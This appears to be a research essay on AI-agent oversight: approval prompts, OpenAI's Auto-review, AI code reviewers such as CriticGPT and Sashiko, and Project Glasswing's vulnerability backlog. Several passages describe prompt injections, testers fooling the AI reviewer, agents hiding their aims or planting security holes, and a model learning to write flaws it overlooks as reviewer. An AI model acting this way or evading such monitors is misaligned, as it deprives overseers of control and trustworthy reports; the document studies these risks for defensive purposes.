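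Users who switch off approval prompts may still be supervising the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites usage records in which experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Watching an agent and stepping in when necessary may be a better use of attention than answering every prompt. But it works only while the user is watching, and an interruption can come too late to prevent damage.

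### OpenAI's Auto-review

In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, which uses a second AI agent instead of the user to answer permission prompts from its coding agent, Codex. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands, but can't use the internet. When Codex requests an action outside the sandbox, the second agent approves or refuses it based on what the user asked for, the security rules and the likely effects.

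Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| All actions | 10,000 |
| Stayed inside the sandbox, so needed no approval | 9,280 |
| Went to the AI reviewer | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Refused, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, after which Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. Auto-review cut that to three, a 240-fold reduction. The size of the reduction depends on what the agent is doing and how tightly the sandbox restricts it.

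The snapshot does not show how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful. To estimate what Auto-review misses, OpenAI used separate test cases, many of them artificial, because its ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous actions.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests that users had approved | 99.1% approved |
| Overeager actions, such as sending data the user did not mean to share | 90.3% refused |
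| Prompt injections that aimed to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% refused |
| Prompt injections of all kinds, including deleting or altering data | 90.2% refused |
| Difficult sessions from a monitoring benchmark | At least one action refused in 96.1% |

According to OpenAI, the reviewer missed most of the remaining prompt injections because it judged them too minor to refuse, and OpenAI's researchers often agreed with that judgment.

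The first test treats the user's approval as the right answer. But OpenAI says it built Auto-review partly because users approve commands they don't understand. So some of the 0.9% of requests that the AI reviewer refused may have been mistakes that the user missed, not false alarms.

Testers misled Auto-review into approving commands it should have refused. It also can't monitor actions inside the sandbox, and an agent hiding its aims could make a harmful request look innocent. OpenAI therefore warns against relying on it to catch such an agent and recommends other kinds of monitoring instead.

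### Low stakes and commercial interests

Anthropic's testers might have read the command they approved more carefully on their own computers, since in the test it could not damage anything they owned. But low stakes may not fully explain the approval, because players of a browser game also had nothing real to lose and caught far more threats.

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyses a game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. Across about 409,000 decisions, the average player caught 66% of the threats. Players missed only 12% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer. Unlike Anthropic's testers, players knew what they were looking for, and about a third of the commands were threats.

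The players and commands differed from those in Anthropic's experiment, so the two catch rates aren't directly comparable. Still, the game suggests that people can recognise many dangerous commands when they expect them, as the research on rare targets would predict. The players also became too suspicious, blocking a routine command that clears out old build files 45% of the time. Only about a fifth of them caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

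Surveys of developers about their real work also provide little evidence that higher stakes make people careful. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Careful code review may falsely reassure them, because a command can delete data or reveal a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

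Developers on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone or disrupt operations, reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven kinds of action. Among developers who had heard of at least one security incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and for how long people had used agents. People who give agents more freedom may run into more problems, so the difference doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless.

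In a second survey, more people described themselves as careful. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handled permission requests, allowing more than one answer. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading prompts defeats the purpose of a fast agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

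Respondents probably overstated how careful they are, and neither survey checked their actual behavior. But both research teams were independent of the companies that sell these tools, and their results agree with the companies' view that many users don't read approval prompts closely.

The companies also have a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. Anthropic published its experiment a week before making auto mode the default on several plans, and it reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. Amazon and the coding-tool company Cursor have also launched automatic review. Gomes and McPeak, writing for Cursor, give the same reason for it as Anthropic does, which is that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts.

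In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests won't keep people safe, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims, especially about prompt injection. Anthropic also leaves unclear how much the testers knew about code. Its article calls them "professional testers", while the caption of its chart calls them "paid developers". In its earlier article on auto mode, Anthropic conceded that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. The experiment doesn't show how well such a person could do, because it measured how people usually behave.

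### Fewer prompts and clearer prompts

If people ignore prompts because there are too many, they might pay attention to a smaller number. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared different numbers of prompts in an experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

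| Who decides | Average number of prompts | Share of the seven unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user decides on every action | 18 | 60% |
| An AI model allows some actions and refers the rest to the user | 10 | 54% |
| The user sets rules in advance for four kinds of action | 10.9 | 40% |

The AI model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user and raised the share of prompts that were about such actions from 39% to 70%, but people did not block more of these actions as a result. People who wrote rules did worst, mainly because they set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

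These results don't rule out a benefit for developers. The study took about 11 minutes on average, too little time to form the habits that develop over months, and even 39% is far above the precision of real permission prompts. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since a participant might have been happy to get the lounge pass.

Clearer prompts could also help, because most prompts show the command but not what it will do. A request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, though the file could contain anything. Salerno and colleagues recommend making important actions easier to review and showing whether the user can undo them. Among their respondents, 77% said they already check more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

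An explanation works only if the user reads it. In Wauters's game, the threat players missed most often was a command to run an ordinary-looking analysis script. The log just above the prompt showed that the script would send data to an outside server, but 65% of players approved the command. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected line-by-line lists of code changes were less likely to approve several risky kinds of action without close review. These developers may be more careful in general, so giving everyone such a list might not have the same effect.

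Amazon's newer system comes closer to testing whether developers pay attention when prompts are rare. Kiro's AI reviewer allows actions it classifies as safe, blocks those it classifies as unsafe and refers uncertain cases to the user. In one week of use inside Amazon, about 30% of actions went to the AI reviewer, which referred roughly 2% of those to the user. That is about six prompts per 1,000 actions, compared with 158 in the earlier data from Kiro's command-line version. Giri and Raina do not report whether people answered the remaining prompts more carefully.

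Amazon or OpenAI could test whether developers review commands more carefully when they see fewer prompts. They could repeat Anthropic's experiment with developers who have worked for months with only a few prompts, and compare them with developers who still approve commands by hand. Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so a short break from prompts is unlikely to be enough. The remaining prompts would also be harder to judge, because the AI reviewer would send developers only the cases it could not decide.

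## Choosing between missed bugs and false alarms in AI code review

Permission prompts cover single commands. The code an agent writes usually gets a separate check when someone proposes adding it to a project. Human colleagues used to do nearly all of this code review, but AI reviewers now do a growing share. Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, does more than one in five code reviews on the site, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. Companies that build AI reviewers have to decide how likely a bug must be before the tool comments on it.

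### From a proposed change to a comment

An AI reviewer starts with the diff, the list of lines a change adds or removes. Suppose a developer edits a function that looks up a customer's account so that the function returns nothing when the account doesn't exist. The change looks harmless in the diff, but a reviewer with access to the repository, the project's full code, can search for every place that uses the function and may find a billing program that always expects an account. It can then write and run a short test and see the billing program crash. It posts a comment about the problem beside the changed line.

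Some AI reviewers split this work into stages. Sashiko, which checks changes to the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), has 11 stages, according to the Linux Foundation's *Sashiko* documentation. The first seven look for different kinds of problem, such as memory errors and security holes. The next three merge duplicates, settle conflicts between earlier stages and filter out false positives, and the last writes an email to the developers. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a similar design, in which several agents look for bugs in parallel and then verify what they found. Anthropic's reviews take about 20 minutes on average and usually cost $15 to $25.

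### When a comment is worth posting

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the AI reviewer that OpenAI built for Codex. They give a rule for the value of a comment:

value = P(correct) × savings − checking cost − P(incorrect) × false-alarm cost

A correct review comment prevents the harm the bug would have caused if nobody had caught it. Checking a comment takes someone's time whether or not the comment is right. A wrong comment can also do further damage, such as a needless edit or lost trust.

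Write p for the probability that the comment is correct, S for the savings, V for the checking cost and F for the false-alarm cost. The comment is worth posting if

pS − V − (1 − p)F > 0

Moving the terms without p to the other side gives p(S + F) > V + F, so the cut-off is

p > (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm costs another 10.

| What the bug would cost | Cut-off |
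|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 115%, so never worth posting |
| 20 minutes | 50% |
| 60 minutes | 21% |
| 10,000 minutes (about a month of one person's work) | 0.15% |

The cut-off exceeds 100% whenever checking the comment takes more time than the bug would waste. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a personal research notebook, which may not be worth mentioning even though the comment would be correct.

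These cut-offs apply to the least certain comment worth posting, not to the average one. An AI reviewer with a cut-off of 21% could still meet Google's limit of 10% useless reports if it were nearly certain of most of its comments.

For very costly failures, the cut-off is close to zero, and the developers' time becomes the limit. At 0.15%, they would check about 670 comments for each real bug, which takes 56 hours. A team with ten hours a week for this can check only 120 comments, however many pass the cut-off. It should then check the comments with the highest expected value instead of relying on the formula's cut-off. A company looking for sabotage is in this position, because almost any suspicion would be worth checking if reviewers had the time.

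The formula also requires a good estimate of p. If an AI reviewer assigns a 60% probability to comments that are right only 30% of the time, each comment about a 20-minute bug wastes six minutes on average. And the formula treats the harm from each false alarm as fixed, but Coverity's experience suggests that this harm grows with the number of false alarms, because each one makes developers less willing to check the next comment.

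### What OpenAI's AI reviewer gained from more context

OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for higher precision because it expected developers to bypass a tool that raised too many false alarms. The simplest way to make this trade is to change the model's instructions. A model told to report only the most critical and certain bugs has higher precision and lower recall than the same model told to share as many findings as possible.

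More context can reduce both missed bugs and false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues had people judge AI reviews of recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 saw only the diff, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. Giving it access to the repository and letting it run code helped it catch more of the critical issues with fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for code review improved the results further.

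Extra computing time mostly reduced false alarms. Even with little computing time, the AI reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs in a test set. But an earlier AI reviewer had found all the serious bugs in that set, and people had confirmed them, so the test can't show whether any new findings were correct.

In everyday use, OpenAI's AI reviewer commented on 36% of the changes Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors edited the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes.

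### Why an edit doesn't prove a comment right

A developer may make a harmless edit just to settle a review comment. OpenAI's developers often have Codex make the edits, so code can change without anyone carefully judging whether the comment was right. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one change to Claude Code went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, presumably without a person weighing every comment.

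Developers may add bugs when they act on false alarms. In *False positive identification rate* (2026), an exchange between readers of the Linux news site LWN, one reader says an AI reviewer could cause more bugs than it catches if developers act on its convincing but wrong comments, rather than ignoring them as people usually assume. Another reader, who uses the AI reviewer Sashiko, replies that its confident claims have so far always been right and that it phrases its weaker comments as doubts. In *Neat*, calvinowens (2026) recalls that Sashiko correctly found a bug but suggested confusing fixes, which misled the developer for a while.

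The lack of an edit also doesn't prove a comment wrong. In a talk about the same work, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz recalls initially rejecting comments on familiar code and discovering only after an hour of investigation that Codex was right. If checking always took an hour, rather than the five minutes assumed above, a comment about a one-hour bug would never be worth posting. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to grade comments also found it hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain. The results on false alarms therefore depend partly on uncertain grades.

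Other measures of developers' reactions have similar problems. Anthropic reports that its engineers mark less than 1% of its AI reviewer's findings as incorrect. But an engineer who ignores a finding may not mark it, just as developers at Google could ignore a report without clicking "Not useful".

The gap between 46% and 53% is also hard to interpret, because the comments on AI-written code may be less accurate or people may be less interested in improving code they didn't write. In the test on known bugs, the AI reviewer found a smaller share of the bugs in Codex-written code than in human-written code, but Trębacz and colleagues still consider it similarly effective on both.

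They compare the two partly because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, and it could learn to write code whose flaws it misses as a reviewer. The edit rate is a weak test for this because when the AI reviewer misses a flaw, it leaves no comment for anyone to act on.

### Checkers for training and checkers for people

OpenAI also uses automated checkers while it trains models to write code. A checker scores the model's attempts at programming tasks, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more common. During training, Trębacz and colleagues want to catch as many mistakes as possible, and they accept that the checker will raise more false alarms.

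The formula shows why. Nobody reads the individual findings, so checking them takes almost no developer time. A false alarm lowers the score of one attempt among many. If that does as much damage as losing one minute of a developer's time, and finding a real bug is still worth 60 minutes, the cut-off falls from 21% to under 2%. The checker can also use extra information about what the task required, whereas an AI reviewer of real changes often has to guess what the developer intended, and a wrong guess can cause a false alarm.

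False alarms in training do little harm only if they don't follow a pattern. If a checker always marks down a harmless way of writing code, the model will learn to avoid it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that too much training against such a checker could make a model's output overly cautious or stylised. They therefore treat the AI reviewer for developers as a separate training task.

### CriticGPT and the people who worked with it

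OpenAI had already faced the trade-off between catching real bugs and reporting invented ones in 2024 with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise ChatGPT's code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the model, which was built to help the people who rated ChatGPT's answers for training. The researchers paid contractors to hide bugs in ChatGPT's code and describe each one, so that they knew what a good critique should find. Contractors then compared critiques without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

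CriticGPT found more of the hidden bugs than human contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring ChatGPT errors.

Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. The researchers could adjust this balance. They sampled several critiques of the same code, gave each a quality score plus a bonus for every problem it listed, and chose the one with the highest total. A larger bonus favoured longer critiques, which missed fewer bugs but invented more problems.

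The researchers also gave some contractors CriticGPT's critique as a first draft:

| Who wrote the critique | Coverage of real problems | Invented problems and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |
| CriticGPT alone | High | Most |

The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own. They improved its critiques mainly by removing false alarms, so pairing them with CriticGPT worked only because they still checked its comments.

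All the code in these comparisons contained a known bug, so the results don't show how often CriticGPT would raise a false alarm about correct code. The researchers came closer to measuring this when they ran CriticGPT on answers, mostly not about code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. CriticGPT therefore helped people find mistakes that others had missed, although about three quarters of its reports did not reveal a serious one. In some of the 24%, a convincing critique may have misled the reader.

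CriticGPT read short pieces of code and could not search a repository. Trębacz and colleagues say CriticGPT shaped their methods but was unsuitable for practical use.

### Sashiko and the Linux kernel

Gushchin (2026) announced in March, in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, that Sashiko was reviewing every change sent to the kernel's main mailing list. Google, Gushchin's employer, pays for the computing. Sashiko's developers took the 1,000 most recent kernel changes labelled as fixes for earlier bugs and checked whether Sashiko would have found those bugs in the original code. It found 53.6% of them.

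This result shows that Sashiko can add to human review, because human reviewers had missed every bug in the test. The Linux Foundation's documentation calls the result, in some sense, above the human level for the same reason. But the developers tested Sashiko only on bugs that had entered the kernel, so nobody knows how many it would have missed among those that human reviewers caught. The documentation also puts false positives "well within 20% range", based on a limited number of manual checks, and describes most of them as a grey zone.

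Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory-management code, soon proposed that authors should have to respond to Sashiko's comments. LWN's *The role of LLMs in patch review* reports that Lorenzo Stoakes and other maintainers objected. Morton had searched for his emails to authors that mentioned Sashiko, and Stoakes (2026) quotes the results in the mailing-list thread *refactor zap_huge_pmd()*. Authors had answered 22 of the emails by saying the code needed changes and two by saying it did not. One reply was unclear, a few concerned other code, and 10 to 15 emails had no answer yet. About 90% of the clear replies supported Sashiko. If all the unanswered emails concerned false alarms, the figure would be closer to 60%.

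Stoakes pointed out that Morton had counted whole reviews, not individual comments. The share of comments that are correct could be much lower. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), an analysis by a Microsoft employee who works on Linux, counted 466 findings in 204 reviews of memory-management changes, or 2.3 per review. If 60% of reviews contain at least one correct finding, and each finding is right or wrong independently, only about a third of the findings are correct.

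The analysis sorted findings by subject but did not check whether they were correct. About 9% concerned bugs that existed before the change. These findings were concentrated in 19% of reviews, where they made up 28% of the text on average. An author may consider such a finding a false alarm about their change, even if the bug is real.

In May, two developers gave opposite estimates of Sashiko's accuracy, neither supported by a count. Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, put its false positives at roughly 80% to 90% and had stopped reading its reviews. Guenter Roeck replied that 80% to 90% of the findings he had seen were correct, and that he trusted Sashiko significantly more than human reviewers.

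Both could be roughly right about the code they see. Another developer in the same discussion suggested that Sashiko may be especially good at finding memory errors, which are common in C but almost absent from Rust, the kernel's newer programming language. If so, Sashiko would have lower precision on Rust code, because that code contains fewer of the bugs it finds best. Kozlowski's view may also persist after Sashiko improves, since someone who no longer reads its comments won't notice the improvement.

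Suppose only 15% of comments are correct. Using the earlier figures for time spent on checking and false alarms, the average comment wastes about five minutes if a missed bug would take up one hour of people's time, but saves more than an hour if it would take up ten. Kernel bugs can affect a great many users, which favours Morton's position. But the users get most of the time savings, while authors and maintainers do the checking.

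A duty to reply would add to that work. If it raised the time spent on each comment from 5 to 15 minutes, the cut-off for a one-hour bug would rise from 21% to 36%. In a message quoted by Morton (2026), Stoakes objected to such a requirement at "50% noise" and suggested waiting until the tool was right more than 90% of the time. Laurent Pinchart objected in the May discussion that Sashiko does not learn from the replies it gets, whereas correcting an inexperienced human reviewer is worth the effort because they improve.

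Other developers were willing to accept some noise. Tso (2026), also in the May discussion, compared Sashiko with Intel's automatic testing service, which kernel developers had welcomed because its reports were useful and mostly correct. Ferreira (2026) reports in *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process* that Torvalds, who created Linux, sided with the AI tools in July. Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that by August, kernel developers were running several advanced models on each change to filter out invented problems.

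### When the AI reviewer finds nothing

Kozlowski's complaint began with a review in which Sashiko found no problem and marked the change "Reviewed-by", a label that kernel reviewers use to state that they see no serious problems left. Trębacz and colleagues worry that teams at OpenAI could likewise start to treat a clean AI review as a guarantee of safety. The risk is greater when the AI reviewer favours precision, because it then reports fewer of the bugs it is unsure about.

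Suppose 100 of a company's changes contain a serious bug. A human colleague catches half the bugs, and so does an AI reviewer. If they miss bugs independently, 25 get past both. But if the colleague stops reading changes that the AI has approved, 50 get through, as many as before the company had an AI reviewer.

The Claude Code team has deliberately reduced human review. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) explain that unresolved findings from the AI reviewers block a change, and that a classifier determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Between June and September, the number of changes the team accepted more than doubled, while the share it later had to undo fell by more than 40%.

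This is encouraging evidence that AI review can replace some human reading without letting more ordinary bugs through. But the team had also added other safeguards, including quick ways to switch off a faulty feature, and switching one off might not count as undoing a change. The measure also covers only problems that someone noticed, so a security hole that an agent planted and that both the AI reviewers and the humans missed would not change the figures.

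## When correct findings exceed the people who can handle them

A more accurate monitor gives people fewer false alarms to read, but they still have to deal with the correct alerts. Suppose the imaginary company widens its search from sabotage to every session in which an agent oversteps its instructions, and 1% of its million weekly sessions qualify. With 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the monitor raises 9,990 alerts a week, and 90% of them are correct. The reviewers can still read only 1,000 alerts, so they see about 900 of the 10,000 bad sessions, and removing every false alarm would raise that only to 1,000.

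In 2026, AI models began finding real vulnerabilities in open-source software (flaws that an attacker could exploit) much faster than people could check and fix them. Anyone can read and reuse open-source code, and the maintainers who look after each project are often volunteers.

### Project Glasswing's figures for May 2026

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026. It gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, so that they can repair their software before attackers have similar tools. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update from 22 May, follows the open-source results from first suspicion to repair.

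The model produced 23,019 candidates, or suspected vulnerabilities, and estimated that 6,202 of them were of high or critical severity. This table covers only the high and critical ones:

| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model rated them high or critical | 6,202 | 27% of all 23,019 candidates |
| People reviewed them | 1,752 | 28% of the 6,202 |
| Reviewers judged them real | 1,587 | 90.6% of the 1,752 |
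| Reviewers judged them real and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% of the 1,752 |
| Anthropic reported them to maintainers | 530 | Not a subset of the 1,094 |
| Maintainers patched them | 75 | 14% of the 530 |

Six outside security firms did nearly all of the reviewing. The 530 reports are not all among the 1,094 because Anthropic had sent some findings to maintainers unreviewed, at their request. It counted 175 of those as high or critical based only on the model's rating. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed vulnerabilities of high or critical severity.

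Several maintainers told Anthropic that they had very little capacity left, and some asked it to slow down its reports because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic says the number of patches is also low because most maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before details become public, and because some patch their software without announcing it.

High and critical bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but 86% of those reported had no known patch. The average presumably covers only patched bugs, so it leaves out the slow cases.

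### What had changed by November

Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities of all severities by 22 May. Its dashboard, updated on 2 November, shows a total of 5,087 across 680 projects (Anthropic, 2026).

| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported after that review | 467 | 1,862 |
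| Reported without it | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic's models added about 640 candidates a week. The firms reviewed about 190 a week, and maintainers patched about 23. By November, at least 28,000 candidates were waiting for someone to review or report them. At 190 a week, the firms would need nearly three years to review them all, even if the models found nothing new. Anthropic describes human review as the step that limits how fast it can report.

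Findings also built up after review. The number that the firms had judged real but Anthropic had not reported grew from 1,259 to 4,147. Some need no report because they duplicate other findings, but Anthropic says limited capacity is delaying reports of many others.

Maintainers had patched 12% of the reported vulnerabilities by November, up from 6% in May. But the number without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,460, and the share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged fell from 91% to 71%. Some reports may have gone unanswered only because they were recent.

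These totals cover only open-source findings. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can't count the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products.

### Why the quality figures disagree

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report. Each entry starts as a code that reveals nothing about the flaw but lets people check later that Anthropic hasn't altered the details. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) examined the ledger in September for the security company VulnCheck. Of 2,736 entries, Anthropic had marked 202 as fixed and 247 as withdrawn or duplicates. Because more entries were withdrawn or duplicates than fixed, Garrity questioned Anthropic's claim at the time that 91.4% of reviewed findings were real.

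The same comparison looks worse in November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixed entries, 419 withdrawn ones and 1,654 duplicates.

But these numbers don't measure how many findings are false. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that a "duplicate" is the same bug as another Anthropic finding, so it can be real. Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it replaces it with a new one that has edited details. The number of fixed entries depends on how fast maintainers work. The ledger also includes findings that the outside firms never reviewed, whereas the 91.4% covers only those they did. Cornelißen likewise concludes that VulnCheck's criticism is partly right and partly based on a misreading of Anthropic's figures.

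Anthropic lowered some of its November totals after discovering that many findings it had reported were duplicates, so maintainers may have spent time on the same bug twice. Garrity also found 18 vulnerabilities that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The longer a finding waits for review, the more likely someone else is to find the bug first, so some of the work of clearing a backlog is wasted.

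Garrity's strongest evidence is that Claude rates findings as more severe than maintainers do. Among findings that both rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. Anthropic explains that maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude doesn't have. It says in its disclosure policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, that it generally defers to the maintainer when they disagree.

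Anthropic's November figures don't show that Claude became better at judging severity, even though the outside firms seem to agree with it much more often. Of the 1,430 findings that Claude rated high or critical, the firms rated 1,373 (96%) high or critical too, compared with 62.4% in May. But the November comparison covers only findings in the ledger. Anthropic prioritizes serious findings when it decides what to report, so the ledger would be missing many that the firms had downgraded or rejected.

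A maintainer can also accept that a finding is a bug but reject it as a vulnerability. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) describes a report from Mythos in May that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false positives that described documented behaviour, and the other was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about 20 bugs not labelled as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of these were false positives.

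Stenberg judged that one of the five claimed vulnerabilities was real, but that roughly 22 of the report's 25 findings were real defects. Other tools had already scanned curl many times, so it probably had fewer easy-to-find vulnerabilities left than most projects. Five claims are also too few to estimate how often such claims are correct.

Anthropic's OSS-Scanner leaves more of the checking to maintainers. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports from the scanner, or 56%, did not describe vulnerabilities. Some of those 19 may have described ordinary bugs, so the share of reports that were entirely wrong could be much lower.

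*Vulnerability Finding*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, calculates a "true positive rate" of about 17% from Anthropic's May figures by dividing the 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities that Anthropic expected to confirm by all 23,019 candidates. But the 3,900 projection covers only the 6,202 candidates that the model had rated high or critical, so the 17% leaves out any real vulnerabilities among the other 16,817.

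The 17% is a reasonable estimate of the share of candidates that would prove serious, if few of the lower-rated ones did. The blog concludes that users of Mythos must check about six findings for each one they fix, or make five needless fixes. That conclusion treats every real bug of medium or low severity as not worth fixing, and it ignores the model's ratings. Someone who wanted only serious vulnerabilities could check just the 6,202 and would need about 1.6 reviews for each one found.

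| Figure | What counts as a success | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 94.2% (Anthropic, November) | A firm judged the bug real, even if it was a duplicate or unlikely to get a fix | 6,376 reviewed findings of all severities |
| 62.4% (Anthropic, May) | Reviewers judged it real and high or critical | 1,752 reviewed findings that the model had rated high or critical |
| 17% (Shostack + Friends Blog) | Anthropic's projection of real high or critical vulnerabilities | 23,019 candidates of all severities |
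| 1 in 5 (Stenberg) | curl's team accepted it as a vulnerability | 5 claimed vulnerabilities |

All four figures can be right, but none is a false positive rate as monitor designers use the term, because nobody knows how many harmless pieces of code the model examined. The figures also don't measure what the model missed. Mythos found one vulnerability in curl, and curl's developers later fixed 18 more in a single release, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*.

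Outsiders can't settle the dispute while most of the details remain secret. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objects that Anthropic expects people to trust figures they can't check. In September, Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched findings, while its ledger marked only 202 as fixed.

### From invented reports to good ones

The curl project had a problem with too many bad vulnerability reports before it had too many good ones. From 2019, it ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting vulnerabilities, and it paid out more than $90,000 for 81 of them. AI models then made it easy to produce what maintainers call "AI slop", reports that look professional but describe nothing real. One example in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) described a crash that did not happen in a function that did not exist, and included invented output from a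 debugging tool.

*Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) estimates that about 20% of submissions in the first half of 2025 were AI slop and only about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. The project received around two submissions a week, so it learned of a real vulnerability about once every ten weeks. The other 75% were not vulnerabilities either. Stenberg suspected that many of these also involved AI, but could not tell for certain.

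curl first tried to discourage such reports. LWN reports that the project asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. It banned offenders, who could simply open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. In January 2026, curl ended the bounty.

Report quality then improved sharply. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) dates the change to around March. Ending the bounty removed the reward for sending in guesses, but AI models were also getting better at finding real bugs, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

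Better reports did not reduce the work. Stenberg says that assessing one takes hours or even days, and that good reports take longer than poor ones. If a maintainer needs half an hour to dismiss an invented report and eight hours to assess a detailed one, replacing ten invented reports with ten detailed ones would greatly improve precision but increase the workload from five hours to 80.

In July 2026, curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, recalls that the maintainers felt relieved within days and returned to new features, documentation and other work that the reports had crowded out. Stenberg did not yet know whether the pause had helped attackers, but the flaws were certainly still there. The project later brought its October release forward to fix a high-severity vulnerability, along with 21 less serious ones.

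Other projects have similar problems. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey in which poor AI contributions affected large projects the most, and the maintainers of those projects named burnout as their top concern.

### Checking, reporting and repairing

Each finding needs three kinds of work, and any of them can cause the delay. Someone has to check whether the flaw is real and how serious it is. Someone has to report it to the people responsible for the code, in enough detail for them to act. Then those people have to fix it without breaking anything else.

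Checking findings can cost far more than producing them. Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security in which a $315 AI scan of a large business application produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, security engineers would need 1,780 hours to check them, at a cost of about $128,000, before anyone fixed anything. Sending findings unchecked leaves this work to the maintainers. In a pilot, GitHub and Microsoft instead checked the findings before sending them, reducing thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

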